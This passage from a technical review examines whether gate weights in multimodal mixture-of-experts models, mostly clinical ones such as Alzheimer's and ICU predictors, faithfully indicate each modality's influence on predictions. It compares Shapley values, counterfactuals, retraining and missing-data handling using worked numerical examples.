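| PET and clinical data | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.42 |

There are six orders in which to add three modalities. PET comes first in two of them and raises the score by 2.00. If it comes second, it raises the score by 0.60 after MRI (from 0.20 to 0.80) and by 3.75 after the clinical data (from −3.00 to 0.75). In the remaining two orders it comes last and raises the score by 0.68. The average is

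φ_PET = (2 × 2.00 + 0.60 + 3.75 + 2 × 0.68) / 6 = 1.62

The same calculation gives 0.21 for MRI and −1.41 for clinical data, and the three values add up to her score of 0.42. MRI has the largest gate weight (0.6), followed by PET (0.3) and clinical data (0.1), but its Shapley value is by far the smallest in magnitude. PET has the largest, with clinical data close behind.

If the tester instead sets the missing terms to zero without rescaling the weights, each modality adds the same amount in every order, so the Shapley values equal the contributions (0.12, 0.60 and −0.30). The two methods differ most for the clinical data, at −1.41 with rescaling and −0.30 without, because rescaling gives the clinical expert all the weight when no other modality is present. Rescaling is appropriate if the model itself rescales its weights when data are missing. To include the gate's response, the tester has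 to compute each v(S) by running the model on the altered record.

Computing exact Shapley values for K modalities takes 2ᴷ model runs per patient, which is practical for most clinical models. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) used four runs for each of 575 people with brain tumours, which took about three minutes per model. Six modalities would require 64 runs per patient.

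The term "Shapley value" applies whatever v measures. Here v is a patient's score, but it can also be a model's accuracy on a whole test set. In *Lluna* (2026), v is how well a fixed model predicts each example, and clinical inputs had the largest average Shapley value on Alzheimer's data. On a different dataset, subtitles had an average Shapley value close to zero (−0.007) but positive interactions with both sound and picture (about 0.029 each). A modality with a small Shapley value can therefore still help in combination with others.

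### Counterfactual references with a separate interaction term

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, report the interaction separately. Their method, for classifiers that take an image and a text, first searches for a counterfactual, a nearby version of the image and text that the model classifies differently. Generative models propose realistic edits, and the search favours those that lower the probability of the original diagnosis. The method then uses the counterfactual as the reference input.

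Let v be the log-odds of the original diagnosis, and let S contain whichever of the image (I) and the text (T) are in their original form. The three terms are

Φ_I = v(I) − v(∅)

Φ_T = v(T) − v(∅)

Φ_IT = v(I, T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

The terms add up to the difference in log-odds between the original and the counterfactual. Ordinary Shapley values would give half of Φ_IT to each modality.

The same formulas work for the 71-year-old's PET scan and clinical data if her MRI scan stays in place. Suppose the search finds a negative PET scan and an even better cognitive score. Her log-odds are 0.42 with the original data, 0.10 with only the clinical data changed, −1.00 with only the PET scan changed and −1.20 with both changed. PET's term is 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.30, the clinical term is −1.00 + 1.20 = 0.20, and the interaction is 0.12. The clinical contribution to her score was −0.30, but the clinical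 term is positive because she is now being compared with someone who did even better on the test.

Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers they had trained to depend on one modality. Each input paired a picture of a digit with text containing an unrelated number, and each classifier had to name either the digit or the number. The method identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier, but so did InterSHAP, a simpler method that also treats whole modalities as players.

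Methods that divide credit among small parts of the input and then add it up by modality were less reliable. The *MM-SHAP* (2022) method chose the right modality for 97 per cent of inputs to the text classifier but only 28 per cent of inputs to the image classifier. The comparison did not include the occlusion method of Gapp and colleagues, but that method also adds up the effects of small parts, so its splits should be checked by replacing whole modalities.

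The main advantage of counterfactuals is that they show what would change the prediction. In one experiment, researchers added a hospital marker to some abnormal chest X-rays, and the classifier learned to use it as a shortcut. The image's average share was 78 per cent when the classifier followed the marker and 19 per cent when there was no marker. Removing the marker from one X-ray changed the prediction from abnormal to normal. Each group had at most ten X-rays, and real shortcuts may be harder to find than a planted one.

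The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. An edit that looks realistic may not make medical sense, and the result depends on which edits the search finds. If the search changes only the text, the image is the same in the original and the counterfactual, so the image and interaction terms are zero even if the model relies on the image.

### What retraining measures

A modality's value can be measured by training a new model without it and comparing performance. *xplainfi* (2026) describes this approach for single variables and groups, as well as the reverse, training a model on one variable alone. As with the Alzheimer's model MREF-AD, the new model can compensate by using the other data, so retraining measures how useful the modality is for the task, not how much the existing model relies on it.

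Suppose a clinic also tests spinal fluid for amyloid, and the result always agrees with the PET scan. In a model with only these two modalities, each expert outputs 2 for a positive result and −2 for a negative one, and the gate always gives PET 0.9 of the weight. A patient with two positive results has a score of 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88. Replacing the PET scan with a negative one lowers the score to 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6, a probability of 0.17, so this model relies heavily on PET. But a model retrained with only one of the tests, whichever it is, would be just as accurate, because both tests carry the same information.

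Combining retraining with Shapley values does not solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each set of modalities. In the example, this approach would give PET and spinal fluid equal credit, although the existing model weights PET nine times as heavily as spinal fluid.

A model can also fail to use a modality that is useful for the task. In the head and neck study by Gapp and colleagues, the model with the vision transformer did not use the image, with a split of 0.00 for the image to 1.00 for patient data. Its c-index, the proportion of patient pairs ranked in the right order, was 0.605. The same kind of image network trained on images alone reached 0.678, while a model trained on patient data alone reached 0.572. These differences are uncertain with only 89 test patients, but they suggest that the images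 held useful information that the combined model did not use.

*UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example of how a model comes to neglect the harder modality. Notes may contain phrases such as "suspected glaucoma", which are much easier to learn from than subtle signs in a photograph.

Removing a modality from a trained model can also lower performance by more than the lost information explains. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports that a model trained on all modalities can do worse with one missing than a model trained only on the modality that remains. The first model has come to depend on the combination. This dependence is part of the model's reliance on the missing modality, but including it in an estimate of how much diagnostic information that modality holds would make the estimate too high.

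There is a good argument for retraining, however. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Otherwise, performance may drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Retraining with the replacement value in the data removes this problem, but the paper acknowledges that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation. When the aim is to explain an existing model, choosing more realistic replacements is better than retraining.

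Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Deshmukh and colleagues, who call it the gold standard in their field, needed 63 additional training runs, one for each combination of seven features and nine seeds.

### Choosing the reference input

Even real scans from other patients can give very different results when used as reference inputs. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have positive PET scans. Replacing the 71-year-old's scan with another positive one might leave her score unchanged, while the negative scan in the earlier example lowered it by 1.42. The average change over many replacement patients would then be −0.71, which describes neither case. Reporting the range of changes is more informative.

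*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares several ways of removing data, including default values, random draws from the dataset, draws that fit the rest of the record, and separately trained models. For a clinical model, the main options are:

- **Zeros** are easy to use but may be unlike any real input. A zero in a standardised table is an average value, but a scan full of zeros is a black image. In the brain tumour study of Swift and colleagues, the interaction between slides and gene activity made up 3.0 per cent of one model's total with averages as the reference, 3.5 per cent with shuffled data and 12.1 per cent with zeros. They attribute the higher figure to unrealistic inputs.
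- **Averages** work well for single numbers, but an average of many brain scans is a blur that no scanner would produce.
- **Another patient's data** are realistic on their own but may not fit the rest of the record. A model's response to a negative PET scan beside a positive spinal fluid test may be arbitrary if the two always agreed in training.
- **Data that fit the rest of the record** avoid such combinations, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends them or retraining for this reason. But they can hide reliance. In the spinal fluid example, a PET scan that fits a positive spinal fluid test would also be positive, so the prediction would not change.
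- **A built-in signal for missing data** is an option if the model saw records with missing modalities during training. It shows how the model responds to having no scan, which may differ from its response to another scan.

The choice of reference can determine in advance how much credit a modality receives. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calculated Shapley values for a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's dementia. Kamalov withheld some modalities and filled the gaps with averages. When the averages also served as the reference, the withheld modalities received no credit, because replacing an average with itself changes nothing. They received 17.8 per cent of the credit when the reference was a sample of training participants, an example of phantom attribution.

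Comparisons between models may be less sensitive to the choice of reference. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) measures how much a non-clinical model's modality contributions shift as it learns new tasks. One training method's drift score was 0.779 with zeros as the reference, 0.812 with an average and 0.864 with a fixed example. A second method had about half as much drift with each reference. Someone asking only which of two models relies more on PET may therefore get the same answer with several references, but should check.

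### Why a fall in cohort accuracy is not one patient's reliance

Many papers replace a modality for all test patients and report the loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, for example, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) calculated Shapley values for four kinds of brain MRI, using test accuracy as the value function v and replacing missing images with zeros. These values show how much each kind of MRI contributes to the model's accuracy across the cohort, but not which one the model relied on for a given patient.

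Replacing a data source can change a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. If replacing the PET scans of 100 patients changes ten diagnoses from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the model relied on PET for those 20 diagnoses. Accuracy also stays the same if a patient's probability of disease falls from 0.95 to 0.55, because the diagnosis doesn't change. Conversely, accuracy could fall by ten percentage points because of ten patients while the predictions for the other 90 hardly move, so the drop doesn't show whether a particular patient's prediction depended on PET.

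Unlike reliance, accuracy also depends on the true diagnosis, so a model can rely completely on a PET scan and still be wrong. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that removing variables and retraining shows which ones matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction.

### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
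| Would a different PET scan change this patient's prediction? | Replace the scan with those of several other patients | One run per replacement, plus one | Records that could not occur |
| How much of the score belongs to each modality when they overlap? | Shapley values with modalities as players | 2ᴷ runs per patient | The answer depends on how the tester represents missing data |
| Which part of the scan or which words mattered? | Occlusion | One run per part, plus one | The parts may not add up to the effect of the whole modality |
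| What would change the diagnosis, and do the modalities interact? | Counterfactual references | About a minute per patient in the published version | The search may leave a modality unchanged |
| Is the PET scan worth having for this task? | Retraining without it | One training run per modality and seed | It does not describe the existing model |

To test the claim that a model "relied mostly on PET for this patient", a tester could replace each modality, and each pair of modalities, with data from each of 50 other patients. With three modalities, this takes 301 runs, including one with the patient's original data. The tester should flag combinations that do not occur in the training data and repeat the test with a second kind of reference input. If replacing PET changes the log-odds more than replacing any other single modality under only one of the two references, the claim should name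 that reference.

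## Comparing gate weights with measured reliance

A tester can check whether a model's gate weights match its reliance on each data source by measuring both for the same patients. Researchers have published few such comparisons, most of them outside medicine. The results range from perfect agreement on artificial data to a consistent negative correlation on simulated brain recordings, partly because the researchers compared the weights with different things.

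### How to run the comparison

The test needs a trained model and a set of patients that the model did not see in training.

1. Run the model on each patient's complete record. Note the gate weights and, if the design allows it, the size of each contribution.
2. Replace one modality at a time with data from other patients, and average the size of the change in log-odds. This is the patient's reliance on that modality.
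3. Within each patient, correlate the ranking of the modalities by weight with their ranking by reliance.
4. For each modality, correlate its weight with the model's reliance on it across patients.
5. Do the same for models trained with other seeds.
6. Run a control that would show agreement if there were any.

With three modalities and 50 replacement patients, this takes 151 runs per patient for each trained model. If the contributions match reliance and the weights do not, the contributions are the better explanation to report.

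Correlations within patients can differ completely from correlations across patients, as in this invented example. Each cell lists the values for MRI, PET and clinical data, in that order.

| Patient | Gate weights | Reliance (change in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 |
| B | 0.55, 0.28, 0.17 | 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 |
| C | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 |

Within each patient, gate weight and measured reliance rank the modalities in the same order, with MRI first and clinical data last. Across patients, the correlation between weight and reliance is −1 for every modality. From patient A to patient C, the weight on MRI rises while reliance on it falls, and for the other two modalities the weight falls while reliance rises. The weights correctly indicate that this model relies mostly on MRI. But a doctor who used them to assess patient C would conclude that the model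 relied on MRI more than usual, when it actually relied on MRI less.

A static prior can also do well within patients when the model relies on the same modality for nearly everyone. To check for this, the tester can give each patient the weights of another, randomly chosen patient and recalculate the correlations. If the average within-patient correlation stays the same, as it would in the table, the ranking of the weights holds no patient-specific information about reliance.

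With three modalities, the rank correlation between gate weights and measured reliance for a single patient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ranking gives a positive value half the time. The tester therefore has to average the correlation over many patients.

A claim about a model's design needs several training runs, although one run with many patients is enough to judge a single trained model. Deshmukh and colleagues calculated one correlation per run and applied a sign-flip test to the nine results. If there were no underlying correlation, each result would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore reverses the signs in every possible way and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Nine runs give 512 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or 0.0039. With five runs the smallest is 2/32,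 or 0.0625, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

A low correlation between gate weights and measured reliance has two possible causes. The weights may not reflect the model's true reliance, or the reliance measurements may be too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. Measuring reliance twice, with different replacement patients, helps to tell these apart. If the two sets of measurements correlate at only 0.4, even a perfect record of the model's true reliance would correlate at only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with either set. Another control is to train the same design on data constructed so that the tester knows how much the model should rely on each source, and check that the analysis recovers this.

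### Gates that followed the informative source

Arevalo and colleagues used planted data of this kind in a test where the gate perfectly followed a hidden switch between two inputs. They repeated the test 1,000 times, with different random seeds and 200 cases per class. The gated model classified better than logistic regression in 370 of the runs and equally well in the rest.

They compared the gate weights with the hidden switch rather than with measured reliance, but in this model the weights should be close to reliance. The model was a single gated unit with only a fixed function after the weighted sum, so no later layer could undo the weighting. The two features that the gate blended were also limited to values between −1 and 1, which restricted how far a large feature could make up for a small weight.

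The gate could match the switch perfectly only because the noise had its own distribution, which made it recognisable from the inputs themselves. A scan blurred by movement might be recognisable in the same way, but a sharp scan that misses the disease would not be. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce faithful weights when the weights enter the final sum and uninformative inputs look different from informative ones, but it does not show that these conditions hold in a clinic.

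*Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026) reports a second favourable result. Its model uses words, voice and video to estimate how positive or negative a speaker's feelings are. Its gates control how much of the encoded sound and video enters a language model. When the researchers removed the video from every clip in a Chinese test set, the gates on video closed and the gates on sound opened, mostly in the earlier layers, although no part of the training objective required this.

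Unlike softmax weights, these gates do not have to sum to one, so normalization does not explain why the sound gates open when the video is removed. The opening is also hard to reconcile with the paper's equations, in which the sound pathway receives only sound and text and so should not be affected by the video. The code may differ from the equations.

This result supports the claim that a gate can respond when a modality is absent. It does not show whether a more open gate goes with greater reliance, because the researchers did not compare changes in the gates with changes in the predictions for individual clips. They also do not show how the gates behave when modalities conflict, for example when someone says friendly words in an angry voice. The 71-year-old's positive PET scan and good cognitive score conflict in this way, and an explanation matters more for her than for a patient whose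 results all agree.

### A film classifier that favours images but needs text

*PQFA* (Wang and Shang, 2026) used the same collection of films as Arevalo and colleagues, and its gate gave more weight to the less important source. The model predicts a film's genres from text and an image. It first uses cross-attention to update each source with information from the other. A gate then blends the two resulting streams in proportions g and 1 − g, with a separate g for each internal feature.

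For most films, the average g was below 0.5, so the image stream had more weight than the text stream. But removing text lowered the F-score far more than removing images. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score was 68.3 on complete data. It fell to 37.0 when the researchers removed the text from 90 per cent of the test films, but only to 64.2 when they removed the image from 90 per cent. The model processes the blended features with simulated quantum circuits, but these do not explain the difference. In a version without the circuits, the F-score fell from 67.6 to 27.8 with text removed and to 63.4 with images removed.

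Wang and Shang explain that text can influence the prediction through both streams, because cross-attention has already carried it into the image stream. They advise against reading the gate values as measures of the causal importance of the raw text and image. The transformer in the lymphoma model causes the same problem.

Arevalo and colleagues' gate blends features that each come from one source, and it generally favoured the text, which was also the better predictor on its own. This fits Wang and Shang's explanation, although the two models also encode text and images differently. The evidence is also selective, because Arevalo and colleagues examined only a subset of their model's gates, chosen because they shared information with the predictions.

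Wang and Shang provide a clear clinical counterexample to treating a gate weight as a measure of reliance when the modalities mix before the gate. They compared averages, so their results don't show whether the films with the highest text weights were also those whose predictions depended most on text. The average g varied little between films, which would make such a pattern hard to detect.

### Seven features of simulated brain recordings

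The most systematic comparison is the EEG study by Deshmukh and colleagues. Their network takes seven features of each simulated recording at five electrodes and estimates four physiological parameters, such as the strength of connections between groups of neurons. The researchers tested a softmax gate and a sigmoid gate, which sets each feature's weight independently.

The gate rankings use each weight multiplied by the size of the standardised feature, averaged over the recordings. The retraining benchmark uses the drop in R², which is the share of the variation in the true parameters that the estimates explain.

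| Feature | Loss of R² without it | Rank by retraining | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Kurtosis and skewness describe how the signal's values are distributed, and the last four features describe its frequencies. The rank correlation between gate weights and the retraining results averaged −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate over nine training runs, and it was negative in every run. Leaving out both total power and dominant frequency weakened the correlations to −0.30 and −0.33.

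A user could not have detected this problem from the model's performance or by comparing the two gates. R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate. The gates also ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. Good performance and agreement between gates are therefore poor evidence that the weights show which features matter.

The raw weights correlated less negatively with retraining, at −0.30 for the sigmoid gate and −0.21 for the softmax gate, so some of the disagreement comes from multiplying by the features' sizes. Standardising gives every feature the same standard deviation, but a feature with a few extreme values stays closer to its average the rest of the time, so its typical size is smaller. This may have lowered total power and kurtosis in the gates' rankings.

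Retraining without a feature tests whether the other features can replace it, not how much the original network relies on it, and here that difference affects most of the ranking. The four frequency features overlap, so a retrained network can do without any one of them even if the gated network relies on it heavily. The high gate ranking of dominant frequency could therefore reflect the gated network's actual reliance on it. Total power is harder to replace because it is the only one of the seven features that changes when the whole signal becomes stronger or weaker.

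Networks retrained without total power reached an R² of about 0.58, while the gated networks reached 0.79 and 0.76. The gated networks could hardly have done this without using total power, yet both gates ranked it at or near the bottom. A feature can have a low weight and still be important to the model, because later layers can enlarge what the gate has shrunk.

The study has limited bearing on individual patients, because the researchers averaged over recordings before ranking the features. All nine runs also used the same task and the same seven features, so the small p-values (0.0039 for both gates) show that the result is stable for this task, but not that gates usually rank inputs backwards. Each weight applies to a feature of one kind of recording, whereas a clinical gate weights whole modalities.

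The study is most relevant to clinical models that weight internal features and then pass them through more layers, as the prostate MRI models do. It is less relevant to a model like NeuroMoE, whose weights appear to multiply finished predictions.

### Removing experts from language models

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts from three mixture-of-experts language models. At each layer, a gate picks four to eight of about 60 experts for each token.

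To shrink a model, engineers often delete the experts that seem least important according to averages over a large body of text. Engmann and colleagues tested four such statistics, including how often the gate picks an expert and the expert's average weight when picked. At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed the active expert ranked highest on a statistic and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should worsen the predictions more.

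Across 60 tests, covering four statistics at five layers of three models, no statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. Each result had to pass two significance tests, one with a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. A few results would have looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but about three in 60 would do so by chance.

Clinical papers often report similar statistics, such as each modality's average weight across a cohort. The results for language models suggest that such an average is weak evidence about any one patient's prediction.

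The researchers also ranked the experts by their weights for the token being processed, which are the closest equivalent of a patient's gate weights. This ranking passed only one of 15 tests, at the last layer of the model OLMoE. The effect size there was 0.23 (the average difference in harm divided by the standard deviation of the differences). If the differences were normally distributed, removing the highest-weighted expert would do more harm than removing the lowest-weighted one at about 59 per cent of positions. That is better than chance but not reliable enough to explain a particular prediction.

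Engmann and colleagues treat this result as a control. They argue that a lack of data does not explain the other failures, because the same method detected an effect here with the same number of positions. This argument is convincing only for layers where removing experts matters. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the prediction error by less than 0.083 on average, compared with 0.431 at the last layer. No ranking could have predicted such small increases well. The test could also have missed small effects, since the margin of error on each effect size was about 0.14.

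The same problem can arise in a clinic when modalities carry the same information. Before correlating weights with reliance, the tester should check that replacing at least one modality changes the predictions, and should also replace modalities in pairs.

In other respects, the comparison may understate how well clinical gate weights reflect reliance. The experts in these language models do not correspond to data sources, and most of the tests examined a layer with many more layers after it. A clinical gate usually weights a few experts close to the final prediction. The paired test is easy to apply to clinical models. For each patient, the tester replaces the modality with the highest weight, then the one with the lowest, and checks which replacement changes the prediction more.

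### The dispute over attention weights

Much of the scepticism about weights as explanations comes from research on attention in language models. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. By their account, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing words with high attention often had little effect. The review credits Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with resolving the apparent contradiction by separating plausibility from faithfulness. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial signal, which researchers have to test by intervening on the model.

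A gate can also produce the same prediction with very different weights. The 71-year-old's total score was 0.42 with weights of 0.60 for MRI, 0.30 for PET and 0.10 for clinical data. With the same experts, weights of about 0.04 for MRI, 0.66 for PET and 0.30 for clinical data give the same total.

This does not make the original weights meaningless. Suppose a negative PET scan again lowers the PET expert's score by 3.0 while the weights stay fixed. The total score falls by 0.90 with the original weights and by 1.97 with the alternative ones. Both sets of weights give the same current prediction for her, but they imply different reliance on PET. Replacing the scan can therefore determine whether a model's actual weights are faithful, while finding other weights that give the same prediction cannot.

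The findings about attention apply most directly to clinical models that mix the modalities before weighting them, because attention in a language model also weights vectors that hold information from several words. They apply less to a gate that weights the predictions of single-modality experts.

### Disagreement about language in a depression classifier

*Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation* (Chen and Huang, 2026) describes the closest clinical example, a depression classifier tested on 186 people in Suzhou, China. A third had major depression, a third had milder symptoms known as subthreshold depression, and a third had neither. The model uses eye movements, facial behaviour and speech transcripts. Its gate receives features from all three, and information about missing data, and weights the internal features of each modality.

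On average, the gate gave the most weight to the face, less to eye movements and the least to language. An extended version of the model adds a transformer that lets the modalities exchange information. The gate's weights followed a similar pattern in this version, but the transformer's attention gave language a relatively larger role. Chen and Huang infer that language contributes mainly through its interaction with the other modalities.

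That is possible, but attention weights don't measure reliance any more than gate weights do. Someone who saw only the gate weights might conclude that an error in the transcript hardly matters, while someone who saw the attention weights would be more cautious. Replacing the transcript and rerunning the model would show which view is more accurate.

Chen and Huang also calculated Integrated Gradients, a method that follows how the prediction changes as each input moves from a reference value to its actual value. Facial features had the largest attributions for 27 of the 28 people in a test set. This agrees with the gate's average ranking and is some evidence that the model relies mostly on the face. It does not show that the gate's weights are right for each person, because ranking the face first for everyone would also have matched the attributions in 27 of 28 cases. A stricter test would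 check whether the people with the highest weights on the face were also those whose predictions depended on it most.

None of the clinical studies cited here compares gate weights with measured reliance patient by patient, although such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The depression model would suit a first attempt. Chen and Huang randomly masked modalities during training, so the model already accepts incomplete records, and leaving out each modality in turn would take only three more runs per person. With 28 people, a correlation across patients would have to be larger than about 0.37 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so a weaker relationship could easily go unnoticed.

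## Reading gate weights when a modality is missing

Many patients have not had every test a model can use. Amyloid PET is expensive, for example, and patients often decline the lumbar puncture needed for a spinal fluid test. Of 763 people with mild cognitive impairment whose records Kamalov examined, 382 had no PET scan and 232 had no spinal fluid results. A softmax gate still outputs weights that sum to one when a modality is missing. Their meaning depends on what the model puts in place of the missing data and on whether it forces the missing modality's weight to zero.

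### What the gate receives in place of a missing test

Suppose the 71-year-old never had a PET scan. The simplest solution is to give the model zeros or an average scan instead. An ordinary softmax gate still puts some weight on the PET expert, because softmax outputs are always positive. If that weight is 0.3 and the expert outputs 0.5 for an average scan, the model adds 0.15 to her score, and a chart of the weights shows 30 per cent for PET even though she had no scan.

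A mask prevents this. *SimMLM* (2025) replaces missing inputs with zeros and sets the raw gate scores of their experts to minus infinity, so softmax gives those experts a weight of exactly zero and the remaining weights sum to one. MREF-AD, the Alzheimer's model with 29 experts, replaces missing inputs with the training-set median so that every expert receives a valid number, then masks those inputs' experts. Zhuang and colleagues sensibly describe the resulting weights as an explanation "conditional on availability".

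A mask removes the missing expert's output from the sum, but the stand-in value may still affect the other weights. In SimMLM, the stand-in values are zeros, and the gate takes them as input when it computes raw scores for the remaining experts. If zero is also a possible value for a real scan, the gate may weight MRI and clinical data as if the patient had the missing scan. A tester can change the stand-in value while the mask stays on and check that the weights stay the same.

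*CLoE* (2026), a model that outlines regions in images, doesn't use stand-in values at the gate. For each available expert, the gate receives only two numbers, which measure how well that expert's output agrees with the outputs of the other available experts, overall and within regions. Experts that disagree with the rest get less weight. When only two modalities are available, each expert can be compared only with the other, so both have the same agreement scores (provided the similarity measure is symmetric). The gate then gives each a weight of 0.5 for every patient, so the weights provide no information about the individual patient.

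Another option is a placeholder vector learned during training. *MoE-Health* (Wang and Yang, 2025) uses one placeholder for all missing modalities and has an expert for each combination of modalities in the training data, such as notes with laboratory values. The gate can learn to detect a missing modality from the placeholder and choose experts accordingly. However, each gate weight belongs to a combination of modalities, and the softmax covers all the experts, so an expert for notes and X-rays could receive weight for a patient without an X-ray.

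### Weight on molecular data that nobody measured

Some models reconstruct the missing data from the patient's other data. In *TMO-Net+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for four types of molecular data from tumours: gene expression, DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA), mutations and changes in the number of gene copies. They trained the model on 8,217 samples from 32 kinds of cancer.

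For each available type m, the model computes a vector of averages μₘ and a variance σₘ², which measures uncertainty. It combines the available types into a shared vector, in which more certain types count for more:

μ_shared = Σₘ (μₘ / σₘ²) / Σₘ (1 / σₘ²)

The expert for type m then receives ½(μₘ + μ_shared) if the type was measured, and μ_shared alone if it was not. The gate takes the outputs of all four experts and applies a softmax without a mask, so a sample with no methylation data still has a positive methylation weight. This weight multiplies a vector that comes entirely from the other three types.

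Even when a data type is measured, its weight partly reflects the other types. If all four types are available and equally certain, the methylation expert's input is 62.5 per cent methylation and 37.5 per cent the other three combined. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe each weight as the "relative contribution" of its type.

The same treatment could mislead the 71-year-old's doctor. Her MRI scan is nearly normal and she did well on the cognitive test, so a PET scan reconstructed from these two sources would probably look negative. If the PET expert outputs −1.5 for the reconstruction and has a weight of 0.3, the total score is 0.12 − 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.63, which gives a probability of 0.35. The largest contribution is labelled "PET", but it only repeats information from the MRI scan and the clinical data. Her real PET scan was positive in the original example and would have raised the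 score.

To test the reconstruction, Liu and colleagues hid one or more data types from complete samples. The average correlation between reconstructed and real values was 0.71 with one type hidden and 0.59 with three hidden. Hiding one type barely changed the combined representation. The reconstructions evidently contain real information, but the other types contain it too. The researchers do not report how much weight the hidden types received.

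Liu and colleagues' results on mutations also show that a weight does not measure the amount of data. In samples with fewer than 300 mutated genes, the median weight on mutations was 0.44, compared with 0.21 in samples with more. They conclude that mutations contribute relatively less when there are many of them, but the weights alone don't show this, because the vector that the weight multiplies may be longer in heavily mutated tumours. When they shuffled the features within one data type, accuracy fell most for gene expression (from 0.993 to 0.952) and less for mutations.

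### A gate based on confidence

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE*, suggest that reconstructing a missing modality from the others can also misdirect the gate. In their model, ConfSMoE, all modalities share one pool of experts, and the gate chooses which experts process each piece of data. They hypothesise that if a model reconstructs missing text from an image, the gate is likely to send that text to an expert that specialises in images.

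When a modality is missing, ConfSMoE averages that modality's data from randomly chosen training patients, then adjusts the average using the patient's own available data. In a test on intensive-care records, filling in zeros instead lowered the F-score from 53.4 to 43.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The model also replaces the softmax weight with a confidence score. For each expert i, a small network outputs a score cᵢ between 0 and 1, and training tries to make

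(cᵢ − p)²

small, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true outcome. The scores don't have to sum to one, so a missing scan does not automatically raise the scores of the experts that process other data.

The scores still don't measure reliance. Zheng and colleagues define p for the whole model, so it is the same for every expert chosen for a patient. Training pushes all their scores towards the same number, which indicates how likely the model is to be right about the patient, not which expert helped. The filled-in data also pass through the experts and can receive high scores. Because the first step uses randomly chosen patients, a tester should run an incomplete record several times to see whether its scores change.

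### Why the remaining weights rise

If the gate's raw scores for the other experts stay the same, masking an expert rescales their weights just as deleting it does, so all of them rise. For the 71-year-old, removing PET changes the MRI weight from 0.60 to 0.86 and the clinical weight from 0.10 to 0.14. This does not mean that the model compensated by favoring MRI, because both weights grew by the same factor, 1.43, and the MRI weight is still six times the clinical one. Only a change in this ratio would show that the gate had responded to the missing scan.

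*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed clinical study of gate weights under missing data. It uses MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records. The model combines 17 structured variables, such as vital signs and laboratory values, with clinical notes and chest X-rays. One version uses the first 48 hours of 6,677 stays to predict death, and another uses 11,230 full stays to identify 25 conditions.

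The model has ten routes, which play the role of experts. Three carry a single modality. Six carry ordered pairs, so that "X-ray updated with notes" is a different route from "notes updated with X-ray", and one combines all three modalities. For patient p and condition c, the model computes

d = Σᵣ R(p, r, c) α(p, r) eᵣ

Here eᵣ is the vector from route r. The activation α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the route is expressed for this patient and is the same for every condition. The routing coefficient R depends on both the patient and the condition, and sums to one over the ten routes. A patient can therefore have different weights for diabetes and for pneumonia. A final layer converts d into a prediction.

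Hooman and colleagues multiply α by R and call the product an effective contribution. The product is still a gate weight in the sense used here, because it leaves out the length and direction of eᵣ. Their model had an AUC of 0.80 for mortality and 0.78 for the 25 conditions, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for MoE-Health, the best of the alternatives they tested.

The researchers simulated a missing modality by switching off every route that uses it and rescaling the coefficients of the others, without retraining. Each modality appears in six of the ten routes, so only four remain. If all ten coefficients had been 0.10, rescaling alone would raise each of the remaining four to 0.25.

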